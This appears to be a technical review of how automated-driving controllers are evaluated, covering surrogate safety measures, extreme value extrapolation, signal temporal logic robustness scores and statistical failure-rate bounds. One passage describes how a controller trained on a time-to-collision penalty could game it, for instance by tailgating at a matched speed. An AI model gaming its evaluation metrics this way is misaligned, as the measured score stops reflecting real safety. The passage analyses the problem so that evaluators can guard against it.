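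Yan, Feng and colleagues add in the conference version, *Safety Metrics Assessment Using Logged Vehicle Trajectory Data*, that they assumed perfect perception. On the road, a measure can also fail because the sensors get the other car's position wrong.

### How often the measures agree

The choice of surrogate measure matters less if most measures give similar answers. Singh and colleagues tested whether they do, using 33 measures in 51 variants. For measures with graded outputs, they checked whether two measures agreed on which of two moments was riskier, or that both were equally risky. For measures with yes-or-no outputs, they checked whether two measures gave the same moment the same label. The agreement index, which is the share of matching answers, averaged 0.650 over all pairs of measures, with a standard deviation of 0.262.

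Agreement depended heavily on the data. On the crash-free German motorway recordings, the graded measures agreed 51.6% of the time, while two measures that ranked moments at random, without ties, would agree half the time. The other data set came from closed-course tests of driver-assistance systems, where 117 of 1,366 incidents involved collisions. On that data, the graded measures agreed 66.3% of the time and the yes-or-no measures 92.4%. So the measures agree much more when a crash is close than in the ordinary traffic that makes up most logs.

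Which of the five test cars ranked worst also depended on the measure. Car 7 had the highest collision rate, and RSS and MPrISM also ranked it last. TTC with a 3 s threshold ranked Car 5 last, and a statistical measure ranked Car 6 last, although Car 6's collision rate was about a ninth of Car 7's. Car 4 never collided, but its TTC was below 3 s 15.3% of the time, almost as often as Car 7's (16.5%). A regulator could therefore change the result of such a comparison by choosing a different measure.

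### Why most alarms are false when crashes are rare

The ROC curve does not depend on how common crashes are, but precision does. Let *p* be the share of trips that end in a crash, *r* the recall and *f* the share of crash-free trips with an alarm. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}.$$

Suppose one trip in 100,000 ends in a crash, and a measure has 95% recall and a 1% false alarm rate. Ten million trips contain 100 crashes, and the measure warns of 95 of them. It also gives about 100,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a thousand is followed by a crash. For half the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000 crash-free trips.

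With the mix of runs that Yan and colleagues used, 50 crashes in 5,050, the same measure would have a precision of 49%. Published precision figures are therefore a poor guide to precision on the road unless the test data contain crashes at a realistic rate, which they rarely do. In *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested several measures on 180 crash and near-crash sequences and 129 safe ones from a study of 100 instrumented cars. Two-dimensional TTC had a precision of 99% when set to catch 80% of the dangerous sequences, but 65% when set to catch 90%, compared with 58% for an alarm on every sequence. Some of the dangerous sequences evidently look no worse than ordinary driving by this measure.

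An alarm without a crash can still be correct, since the driver may have narrowly avoided one. But evaluators cannot treat the number of low TTC values as the number of expected crashes. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) notes that many encounters with a TTC below 1.5 s end safely, and concludes that surrogates are reliable for ranking severity but not for quantifying absolute risk.

### Extrapolating from near misses to a crash rate

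Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that estimates the probability of events more extreme than any on record. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a 100-year flood from a shorter record. Traffic researchers use it to estimate crash frequency from near misses. Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, use a version that works as follows:

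1. Take the lowest TTC of each encounter and reverse its sign, so that a larger number *z* is worse. A TTC of 1.5 s becomes −1.5, and a crash is any value of 0 or more.
2. Choose a threshold *u*, such as −1.5, and keep only the encounters beyond it. Diagnostic plots help to find a threshold around which the fitted parameters stay stable.
3. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses *y* = *z* − *u*. The theory shows that, under broad conditions, excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow this distribution:

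$$G(y) = 1 - \left(1 + \xi\,\frac{y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

4. Read off the probability that an encounter beyond the threshold goes all the way to a crash:

$$R = \left(1 + \xi\,\frac{0-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

5. Scale the result up from the observation period to a year.

The scale σ describes how widely the excesses spread, and the shape ξ describes how quickly the tail thins out. If ξ is negative, the tail ends at a finite point, and if this point comes before zero, the model implies that crashes are impossible. Suppose that *u* = −1.5 s, σ = 0.5 s, and two encounters a day go beyond the threshold. The prediction then depends strongly on ξ:

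| ξ | Chance that such an encounter is a crash | Crashes per year |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 1 in 256 | 2.9 |
| −0.30 | 1 in about 2,150 | 0.3 |
| −0.35 | 0 | 0 |

Estimates of ξ often vary by more than this. Liu and colleagues simulated one hour of traffic five times at each of five junctions in Leeds. At one junction, ξ ranged from −0.53 to −0.29 across the five repeats.

The researchers compared the predictions with police records from 2021 to 2023, which showed between 0.33 and 2.67 crashes per year at each junction. In one version of the simulation, a model trained on over 1,000 hours of real traffic drove the cars. All five predictions fell within the 95% confidence interval of the actual rate when the researchers fitted each repeat separately and averaged the results, but only three did when they pooled the repeats before fitting. The intervals are wide (0.21 to 2.92 for a junction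 with one crash a year). At one junction, pooling lowered the prediction from 1.79 crashes a year to 0.01, even though the simulated traffic was the same.

The last step also has a problem. Liu and colleagues' formula for the yearly count multiplies *R* by the ratio of a year to the observation period. But *R* is the probability for a single encounter beyond the threshold, so the formula should apparently also multiply by the number of such encounters, which would raise the predictions.

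A second version of the simulation used a traditional rule-based driver model with default settings. Its near misses gave invalid fits at four junctions and a prediction of zero at the fifth. Extreme value theory cannot correct for simulated drivers whose near misses are unrealistic.

The method also assumes that crashes lie on the same tail as near misses, so that a crash is a near miss that went slightly further. This is plausible for a driver who occasionally brakes a little late, but less plausible for a controller that brakes well for every vehicle it detects and fails to detect a stationary lorry. Such a controller could have very few near misses before its first crash.

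In the Leeds study's simulation of one junction, the trained driver model crashed at a rate equivalent to 47,304 crashes a year, while extrapolation from its near misses gave 4.25. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model imitates human near misses well and human crashes badly. If this model were instead the learned controller under test, the extrapolation would have underestimated its crash rate by a factor of about 11,000.

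Some studies do not extrapolate to actual contact. Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025), in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, use data that automated vehicles recorded at 28 sites along a Miami boulevard. They fit a related distribution to the lowest TTC in each time window and report areas under the ROC curve between 0.75 and 0.89. But they define crash risk as the probability that TTC falls below a set threshold, so these scores do not show that the model predicts crashes.

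### Learned risk scores

Another approach is to learn the measure from data. Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2026), in *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale*, developed a score called GSSM, which learns how much space drivers normally leave in a given situation and treats unusually tight spacing as risky, without training on crash data. *Learning Collision Risk from Naturalistic Driving with Generalised Surrogate Safety Measures* reports that, on 2,591 real crashes and near-crashes, a basic version reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.9 and warned a median of 2.6 s ahead. Li and colleagues raise the objection that unusual driving can be safe and common driving can be dangerous.

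Li and colleagues train a network on comparisons between pairs of moments. They assume that a later moment in a sequence leading to a crash is riskier than an earlier one, that a moment from a dangerous sequence is riskier than one from a safe sequence, and that shrinking the gap or raising the closing speed makes a situation riskier. The network learns a score *R* such that moment *a* is riskier than moment *b* with probability σ(*R*(*a*) − *R*(*b*)), where σ is the logistic function. On the 100-car data, its precision was 99% when it caught 90% of the dangerous sequences, and its warnings came 4.3 s ahead on average, compared with 3.3 s for two-dimensional time-to-collision.

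FutureRisk, which Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Trajectory Is Safer?*, introduced, keeps a formula at its core and limits what the network can change. The formula gives the time a car needs to be safe:

$$\tau = t_{\text{react}} + \frac{v_{\text{close}}}{a_{\text{avail}}} + \epsilon$$

The time τ is the sum of the reaction time, the closing speed divided by the available braking, and an allowance for uncertainty. With a 1 s reaction time, a closing speed of 8 m/s, braking of 6 m/s² and no allowance, τ is 2.3 s. The network can adjust this value to suit the situation, but can at most halve or double it. A second part of the network estimates the time until a critical event, which is a collision or an unusually hard evasive manoeuvre. FutureRisk combines this estimate with τ into a risk *R*<sub>j</sub> for each other road user, applies a further bounded correction, and computes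 the risk of the whole run as 1 − ∏(1 − *R*<sub>j</sub>). This total rises with the number of road users (ten with a risk of 0.1 each give 0.65), so Luo and colleagues compare runs only when the surrounding traffic is the same.

On DeepAccident, a set of simulated accidents and ordinary driving, FutureRisk had an area under the ROC curve of 0.793. Given one run with a collision and one without, it ranks the collision higher about 79% of the time. The best competing measure, a two-dimensional TTC, had 0.685, GSSM had 0.567 and RSS had 0.529. FutureRisk's result is better, but not very high for a score computed from the whole recorded run, including the moments up to contact. GSSM did well on real crashes, so its poor result here suggests that a learned score may not transfer well to new data.

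Checking whether a score ranks crash-free runs correctly is even harder, because nobody knows their true risk. Luo and colleagues used the hardest evasive acceleration in each run as a stand-in. FutureRisk's rank correlation with this acceleration was 0.276, lower than RSS's 0.363. When they removed the training signal for critical events, FutureRisk's agreement with collisions rose slightly, to 0.821, but its correlation with evasive acceleration fell to 0.082. A developer who chose the version that best predicts collisions would therefore get a worse ranking of crash-free runs.

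FutureRisk also scored four driving planners on at most 15 scenes each. It ranked UniAD as safer than VAD, even though UniAD had the higher collision rate. Almost the whole difference came from one scene. UniAD collided in that scene and scored 0.962, while VAD came within 3.4 m of another road user without colliding and scored 0.975.

### What surrogates can still do

Surrogates are useful even if none of them predicts crashes accurately. A developer can compute TTC from existing logs on the first day of testing and use it to distinguish between crash-free runs. If a new software version doubles the time spent below 1.5 s of TTC on the same routes, the developer has good reason to look at the recordings, even if nobody can say how many crashes the change implies. Even when only one alarm in a thousand is followed by a crash, reviewing the alarms means looking at about 1% of the trips, which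 contain 95% of the crashes.

Such testing works best when the surrogate is used only for measurement. *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* (2026) notes that most benchmarks for automated driving use TTC both to assess risk and to guide behaviour. Luo and colleagues describe how nuPlan, for example, includes the lowest TTC in a planner's overall score. Salah and colleagues review work that builds surrogates directly into controllers as objectives or constraints.

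A controller that learns to score well on a measure can exploit whatever the measure leaves out. For example, if training penalizes every moment with a time to collision (TTC) below 1.5 s, the controller could avoid all penalties while tailgating at a matched speed, or while closing in on a slower car and braking just enough to hold TTC at 1.5 s.

There is little direct evidence of how much this matters. None of the studies above trained a controller on a surrogate and then compared its crash rate with that of a controller trained differently. The closest example concerns the collision rate itself. Luo and colleagues point out that in the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a contest for simulated road users, a policy that never moves has a collision rate of zero.

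To reduce the problem, an evaluator can ask which measures the developer used in training, then score the controller with others that rely on different assumptions. Modified TTC would be a poor check on a controller trained with TTC, because neither accounts for a car that is about to cut in from the next lane.

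## Writing a temporal requirement and scoring recorded runs against it

Many driving rules depend on the order of events, which the minimum TTC doesn't capture. For example, a driver left close behind another car after a cut-in may have done nothing wrong, but should soon widen the gap. Evaluators can write such a rule in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on how measured quantities change over time, and use a program to check each recorded run against it. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Ničković, 2004) introduced STL, originally for electronic circuits.

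### From a sentence to a formula

Take the rule "if headway drops below 1 s, restore it within 3 s". Let *h* be the headway measured from bumper to bumper, which is the gap time defined earlier. The smallest building block of a formula is a predicate, a comparison such as *h* < 1 that is true or false at each moment. The usual logical operators (not, and, or, if–then) combine predicates, and three temporal operators spread them over time. Each has a time window that starts from the moment *t* at which the evaluator applies it:

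| Operator | Name | True at time *t* if |
|---|---|---|
| G<sub>[a,b]</sub> φ | Always | φ holds at every moment from *t* + *a* to *t* + *b* |
| F<sub>[a,b]</sub> φ | Eventually | φ holds at one or more moments from *t* + *a* to *t* + *b* |
| φ₁ U<sub>[a,b]</sub> φ₂ | Until | φ₂ holds at some moment in the window, and φ₁ holds at every moment from *t* up to then |

The headway rule becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\big(h < 1 \;\rightarrow\; \mathbf{F}_{[0,3]}\; h \ge 1\big),$$

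where G without a window covers the rest of the run. At every moment, either the headway is at least 1 s, or it reaches 1 s at some point in the next 3 s.

This translation is faithful but permits more than most people would want. A car that tailgates at 0.5 s satisfies it if its headway reaches 1 s for an instant every three seconds. If the headway should also stay restored for two seconds, the second half has to be F<sub>[0,3]</sub> G<sub>[0,2]</sub> *h* ≥ 1. Maler and Ničković use the same nesting to require that a signal settle after a trigger, with its magnitude dropping below 1 within 600 time units and then staying there for at least 300.

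People often get such formulas wrong. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a survey question that asked for this rule: at some time in the first 30 seconds, the speed will go over 100 and stay above 100 for 20 seconds. A respondent with a background in formal logic answered

$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,30]}\big(v > 100 \;\rightarrow\; \mathbf{G}_{[0,20]}\; v > 100\big).$$

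Every possible run satisfies this formula, even that of a parked car. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the if–then statement is true at that moment because its condition is false. Otherwise, the speed is above 100 for the whole 30 seconds, and the statement is true at time 0. The correct formula is F<sub>[0,30]</sub> G<sub>[0,20]</sub> *v* > 100, which has no if–then statement.

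Dokhanchi and colleagues built a checker that looks for logical faults in a formula before anyone tests a system with it. They ran it on 87 formulas from a study in which 20 people from a university and ten from industry had translated automotive requirements with a graphical tool. The checker found faults in 19 of them. Five were always true or impossible to satisfy, nine more contained a redundant condition, and another five contained a part that made no difference to the result. One formula took 11 hours to check. The true number of mistakes may be higher, since a formula can be logically sound and still differ in meaning from the original requirement.

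An STL formula is also limited to describing a single run. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan, in *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish single-run requirements from those about many runs together, such as a mean time to failure. STL therefore can't express the requirement that no more than one run in a thousand ends in a collision, although an evaluator can use it to identify the runs that do.

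### Scoring a run with robustness

A pass or fail does not distinguish a headway of 0.99 s from one of 0.2 s. Evaluators therefore also compute the robustness ρ, a number that is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it breaks it. Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, developed the idea for an older timed logic. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, give it as a set of recursive rules for STL. A predicate has the form *f*(*x*) ≥ 0, and its robustness is simply the value of *f*. For *h* ≥ 1 this is *h* − 1. The other rules replace "and" with a minimum and "or" with a maximum:

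$$
\begin{aligned}
\rho(\neg\varphi, t) &= -\rho(\varphi, t)\\
\rho(\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2, t) &= \min\{\rho(\varphi_1,t),\, \rho(\varphi_2,t)\}\\
\rho(\varphi_1 \rightarrow \varphi_2, t) &= \max\{-\rho(\varphi_1,t),\, \rho(\varphi_2,t)\}\\
\rho(\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\varphi, t) &= \min_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, t')\\
\rho(\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\varphi, t) &= \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, t')\\
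\rho(\varphi_1 \mathbf{U}_{[a,b]} \varphi_2, t) &= \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \min\Big\{\rho(\varphi_2, t'),\; \min_{t'' \in [t,t')} \rho(\varphi_1, t'')\Big\}
\end{aligned}
$$

"Always" takes the worst moment in its window and "eventually" takes the best.

Suppose the follower drives at a constant 30 m/s, and a log records the headway once a second. After second 6 the headway stays at 1.1 s.

| Second | Headway (s) | Gap (m) | *h* − 1 | Best *h* − 1 from now to 3 s later | TTC (s) |
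|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 36 | 0.2 | 0.2 | – |
| 1 | 0.9 | 27 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 24 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 21 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 24 | −0.2 | 0.1 | Infinite |
| 5 | 0.9 | 27 | −0.1 | 0.1 | Infinite |
| 6 | 1.1 | 33 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Infinite |

At second 1 the headway is below 1 s, so the rule requires a recovery by second 4. The best headway between seconds 1 and 4 is 0.9 s, which gives 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. The if–then rule takes the larger of *h* − 1 at the present moment and the best value of *h* − 1 in the window. Because the window includes the present moment, the result always equals the best value in the window. "Always" then takes the minimum of the fifth column, so the robustness of the run is −0.1 and the run violates the requirement.

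Each value in the TTC column is the gap divided by the closing speed over the preceding second. The lowest is 27/9 = 3.0 s, so the run passes even with a threshold of 3 s. TTC is high because the follower soon closes only slowly, and then not at all. The follower's mistake is staying too close for five seconds, which no single TTC value captures.

The size of the score also shows how much measurement error the verdict can tolerate. Donzé and Maler restate Fainekos and Pappas's result that if the robustness is *r*, the verdict stays the same as long as the value of every predicate changes by less than |*r*| at every moment. In the example, each headway could be wrong by almost 0.1 s, or 3 m of gap, and the run would still be a violation. If the sensors can be wrong by 5 m, an evaluator cannot tell from the log whether the car broke the rule.

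A program computes the score from the inside of the formula outwards. It first calculates *h* − 1 for each headway value in the recording, then takes the largest result in each window, and then takes the minimum of those. Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues (2018), in *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems*, explain that the amount of computation grows linearly with the length of the recording. Whether a system satisfies an STL formula in all its runs is undecidable (no algorithm can settle every case), even for simple classes of systems.

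Robustness does not measure how late a response came. The headway in the table recovers at second 6, two seconds after the deadline, but if it had stayed at 0.9 s from second 5 onward, the robustness would still be −0.1. Donzé and Maler therefore define a second score, time robustness, measured in seconds. In one version, a predicate's time robustness is how long its present truth value will last, with a minus sign if the predicate is false. The minimum and maximum rules then apply as before. At second 4, the headway will stay below 1 s for another two seconds, so the run's time robustness is −2 s. If the headway never recovered, the time robustness would be as negative as the length of the log allows.

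### ROVER: checking a policy from its recorded runs

Sakano and colleagues' ROVER, first presented as *SAFE-SMART* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025), lets a regulator use these scores without access to the controller. The regulator writes rules in plain language and translates them into STL by hand. The developer supplies recorded runs, and a program called TeLEx computes the robustness of every run for every rule. The developer then changes the controller's training reward, retrains the controller, and submits new runs.

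The regulator receives the percentage of runs that satisfy each rule, along with summary scores. For a rule φ and a set of recorded runs, two of these are

$$\text{TRV} = \sum_{\text{runs } x} \rho(\varphi, x), \qquad \text{LRV} = \min_{\text{runs } x} \rho(\varphi, x).$$

The Total Robustness Value (TRV) should reflect typical behaviour. The Largest Robustness Value (LRV) is, despite its name, the lowest score, and it identifies the worst run. The later ROVER version adds the Average Violation Robustness Value (AVRV) for the average severity of violations.

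The researchers tested the method on two controllers that they had trained by reinforcement learning. One drives a lap in the video game *Super Mario Kart*, without opponents. Its three rules are that the speed stays below 900 metres per minute, that a car which leaves the track returns within 60 time steps, and that it finishes the lap within 1,100 steps. The other steers a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, to a random goal among obstacles in a simulated 5 × 5 m arena. It has to end any sharp turn within 50 steps and then turn gently for at least 5, reach its goal within 800 steps, and move away within 50 steps if it comes within 0.5 m of an obstacle. In STL, the track rule and the turning rule are

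$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{off track} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,60]}\ \text{on track}\big), \qquad \mathbf{G}\big(|\dot\phi| > 0.2 \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,50]}\,\mathbf{G}_{[0,5]}\ |\dot\phi| \le 0.2\big),$$

where φ̇ is the rate at which the robot's heading changes.

After the first evaluation, the researchers raised the racing driver's penalty for leaving the track, added one for speeding and weakened the one for slow laps, since it rewarded speed. For the robot they raised the penalty for being near obstacles and added a small one for jerky turning. The table gives the results for 100 runs before and 100 runs after retraining:

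| Rule | Runs that satisfy it | TRV | LRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing: speed limit | 30% → 83% | −13 → 1,008 | −12 → −10 |
| Racing: return to track | 8% → 99% | −1,740 → 80 | −19 → −19 |
| Racing: finish lap in time | 86% → 100% | 86 → 100 | 0 → 1 |
| Robot: end sharp turns | 9% → 36% | −1.43 → −0.45 | −0.03 → −0.03 |
| Robot: reach goal in time | 18% → 54% | −39.6 → −13.87 | −1.65 → −0.88 |
| Robot: leave obstacles | 45% → 67% | 2.05 → 10.09 | −0.23 → −0.23 |

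Satisfaction rose for every rule, and the increases are unlikely to be due to chance (the largest p-value is 0.0066). The other two columns require more careful interpretation.

The worst score for the track rule stayed at −19 while satisfaction rose from 8% to 99%. The totals suggest that −19 is a fixed score for any failure. They match exactly if every passing run scored 1 and every failing run scored −19: 8 − 92 × 19 = −1,740 before retraining, and 99 − 19 = 80 after it. If so, the unchanged worst score does not show that the remaining failure was as severe as the earlier ones, because a car that came back one step late would score the same as one that never came back. It would also mean that LRV could improve only if all 100 runs passed. The lap rule has a similar problem. Its figures fit a score of 1 for each finished lap and 0 for each failure, although the researchers define 0 as exactly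 satisfying the rule.

LRV is more informative for the speed limit, where the score is a real margin. Before retraining, 70% of the runs broke the limit, but if LRV is in the units of the rule, the fastest reached only 912 metres per minute, 1.3% over.

TRV adds up scores across runs, so good runs can cancel out bad ones and hide violations. Before retraining, the robot's TRV for the obstacle rule was positive even though 55 of the 100 runs broke the rule. The tables also label TRV "average performance", but −1,740 cannot be the average of scores that are never below −19. The later ROVER version still defines TRV as a sum, but its reported values look like means. A regulator who compared the two versions by TRV could mistake this apparent switch from sums to means for a change in behaviour.

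The headline figures also have problems. The first version reports relative increases, such as 1,138% for the track rule and 16% for the lap rule. ROVER, whose tables differ slightly from the one above, states a mean gain of 43.8 percentage points over the six rules. That mean requires a 53-point gain on the sharp-turn rule, but the table shows a rise from 9% to 36%, or 27 points, which lowers the mean to 39.5. The mean gain is still large, but after retraining the robot broke the sharp-turn rule in almost two-thirds of runs.

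It's also unclear how much of the robot's improvement came from the feedback. The researchers describe the first version as "not well trained" after 500 episodes, and the second trained for a few hundred more. They did not give another copy the same extra training with the old reward. Because the new rewards penalize much the same behaviour as the rules, higher scores show that the training worked but don't show whether the rules were the right ones.

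Finally, the researchers ran both versions of the robot controller on a real TurtleBot3 in a 2.5 × 2.5 m enclosure, at half speed. The first version often failed to reach its goal. The retrained version reached it, but turned more often than in simulation. The researchers compared the recorded paths and did not give a satisfaction rate for any rule on the real robot.

### Runs that pass because nothing happened

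A run in which the headway never drops below 1 s satisfies the headway rule but gives no evidence about whether the controller restores a short headway. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. The robustness score does not show whether a run satisfied the rule in this way. A car that holds a headway of 1.1 s throughout scores 0.1, as does one whose headway drops to 0.9 s and returns to 1.1 s a second later.

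Suppose 95 of 100 runs never trigger the rule, and the controller restores the headway in time in four of the other five. An evaluator needs both the satisfaction rate over all runs, which is 99%, and the rate over the five runs that required a response, which is only 80%.

Dokhanchi and colleagues give a simple way to separate the runs. For each if–then statement in the rule, the program checks a second formula, which states that the trigger never occurs. For the headway rule this is G(*h* ≥ 1), and any run that satisfies it is vacuous. The program must look for the trigger only at times when it could affect the verdict, and it finds these by adding up the windows around it. In the rule

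$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,60]}\big(a \rightarrow \mathbf{G}_{[4,6]}(c \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}\, d)\big),$$

the trigger *a* matters from 0 to 60 s, and *c* matters from 4 to 66 s.

Three of the six rules in the ROVER experiments have this if–then form, and the tables do not separate vacuous passes from other passes. The retrained racing driver may have passed the track rule in 99 runs because it learned to return quickly, or because it seldom left the track. Staying on the track is better, but in that case the runs contain little evidence about what the driver would do if something pushed it off.

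### Events between samples and after the end of the log

The rules for robustness refer to every moment, but a log contains only samples, so the evaluator has to assume how the signal behaves between them. The score can depend on that assumption. The algorithm that Bartocci and colleagues present holds each value until the next sample, which gives −0.1 for the headway run. Donzé and Maler's algorithm interpolates linearly between samples. The worst window then runs from 1.5 s to 4.5 s, the best headway in it is 0.85 s, and the score is −0.15.

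Neither assumption helps if something brief happened between two samples, such as a wheel clipping a kerb. To rule this out, the evaluator needs to know how fast the quantity can change. Suppose the two cars' speeds never differ by more than 10 m/s, so that the headway at 30 m/s changes by at most a third of a second per second. No moment is more than half a second from a sample, so the true headway is never more than 0.17 s below the nearest recorded value. Since the lowest recorded headway is 0.7 s, the true headway never fell below 0.5 s, though it may have fallen below 0.6 s. In *Robust Sampling for MITL Specifications*, Fainekos develops a general framework of this sort for testing requirements on continuous signals using only discrete-time analysis.

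Logs can also stop before a deadline. If the headway log ended at second 3, the follower would still have one second left to recover. Bartocci and colleagues describe several conventions for such cases. Under a common one, "eventually" fails if the event has not occurred by the end of the log, and "always" passes if nothing has broken it so far. The shortened run would then score −0.3, lower than the complete run, even though the deadline hasn't passed. The same convention is lenient for "always", because a car that crashes after ten seconds is checked against the speed limit for only those ten seconds.

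A more careful monitor can also return "unknown", or it can return the interval of scores the run could still reach. At second 3 the interval for the headway rule is −1 to 0.2, because the headway could fall to zero or recover at once. At second 4 the upper end drops to −0.1, so the run violates the rule whatever happens next.

### Scores that cannot be compared

A developer can't meaningfully add a score of −12 on the speed limit to one of −0.03 on the turning rule, or compare them to decide which problem to fix first, because the speed score is in metres per minute and the turning score is in units of turning rate.

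The same difficulty arises within a single formula. Consider the rule "stay below 15 m/s until the pedestrian is at least 5 m from the car's path, which must happen within 3 s", and suppose a run contains these values:

| Second | Speed (m/s) | Speed margin | Pedestrian's distance (m) | Distance margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 3 | 2 | −3 |
| 1 | 13 | 2 | 4 | −1 |
| 2 | 14 | 1 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
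| 3 | 16 | −1 | 8 | 3 |

If the waiting ends at second 2, the smallest relevant margin is 0.5, from the distance. If it ends at second 3, the smallest is 1, from the speed at second 2. "Until" takes the larger of these two values, so the robustness is 1. Logging the same speeds in km/h multiplies the speed margins by 3.6 and raises the robustness to 3. The choice of units changes the size of the score but not whether the run passes.

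Corso and colleagues warn that variables with large values can dominate the robustness, which matters most to evaluators who use robustness to steer a search for failures. One remedy is to divide each margin by the range of its variable, but they point out that the range may not be known in advance. Even with sensible scaling, somebody has to decide how many metres of distance should count as much as one metre per second of speed, which is a safety judgement that the logic doesn't settle.

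### Rules that nobody wrote

None of the three rules in the ROVER experiments forbids a collision, even though the first version of the controller sometimes hit the outer walls. A run that ends against a wall would presumably fail the rule about reaching the goal in time, but it would look like a slow run. A robot that bumps into an obstacle and backs off within 50 steps could pass all three rules.

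Some rules are looser than their names suggest. Under "Stay on Track", the racing driver may spend 60 of every 61 steps on the grass. "No Sharp Turns" allows sharp turns of up to 50 steps. The obstacle rule requires the robot to retreat to a distance of "X m", but the paper doesn't give a value for X, so another evaluator could not repeat the check exactly. A regulator could find gaps like these by looking for the most objectionable run that still passes, and could then tighten the formula.

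Even with better formulas, an exact score for a recorded run proves nothing about unrecorded runs. The retrained racing driver's 99% satisfaction rate for the track rule was measured on one empty track, and it could be much lower with a single opponent.

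## Bounding the failure rate from a set of runs

After retraining, the racing driver in the ROVER experiments broke the track rule in one run out of 100. Its true failure rate could still be well above 1%. A driver that fails in 4% of runs would fail at most once in about 9% of batches of 100 runs. Evaluators therefore calculate the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with the runs they have seen.

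### Runs without a failure

Suppose each run contains a violation with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 100 runs this chance is 37% if *p* is 1%, but only 0.6% if *p* is 5%, so a clean batch is strong evidence against a rate of 5% and very weak evidence against a rate of 1%. To get a bound at 95% confidence, the evaluator finds the rate at which a clean batch would have a chance of exactly 5%:

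$$(1-p_U)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. After 100 clean runs the bound is 2.95%, so the controller may still fail about once in 34 runs. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes 2,995,731 clean runs, or nearly six years of testing at one run a minute.

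The 95% confidence level describes the method, not the particular controller. Whatever the true failure rate is, at most 5% of batches give a bound below it. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n* instead of 3/*n*.

### Runs with some failures

If *k* of the *n* runs fail, the evaluator looks for the rate at which *k* or fewer failures would have a chance of 5%:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

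Statisticians call this the exact binomial or Clopper–Pearson bound. With *k* = 0 it reduces to the formula for clean runs.

| Failures | Bound after 100 runs | Runs needed for a bound of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.95% | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.2% | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.2% | 10.5 million |

The racing driver's failure rate on the track rule could therefore be as high as 4.7%. A test with one failure can still establish the same bound as a test with none, but it needs over 50% more runs.

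### The RAND calculation

In 2016 the research organisation RAND applied this formula to driverless cars. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, treat each mile as a run and each death as a failure. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the chance of getting through a mile without a death was 1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The number of miles without a death that would show a rate no higher than this, at 95% confidence, is

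$$n = \frac{\ln(1-0.95)}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million}.$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. For reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles), the same formula gives 3.9 million miles, and for reported crashes (190 per 100 million) it gives 1.6 million.

These are minimum distances, and a fleet that is only slightly better than human drivers would usually fail the test. If its true death rate were 20% lower than the human one, it would have only a 9% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculate how far such a fleet must drive to have an 80% chance of proving its advantage. With λ₀ as the human rate and λ as the fleet's rate,

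$$n = \lambda\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{\lambda_0-\lambda}\right)^2 \approx 11 \text{ billion miles}.$$

The two constants come from the normal distribution and correspond to 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the normal distribution is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection matters little for a 20% improvement, where the calculation involves about 100 expected deaths. But for an 80% improvement, the formula gives 177 million miles, which is too low because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. An exact calculation gives about 580 million miles, with up to two deaths allowed.

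### Waymo's record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in RAND's calculation. On its safety page it reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below its human benchmark of 3.77. That is about 180 crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within about 15%. When the fleet had driven only 7.14 million miles, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), who work at Waymo, reported a rate of 0.41. That rate was based on about three crashes, so its exact 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 1.2 per million miles.

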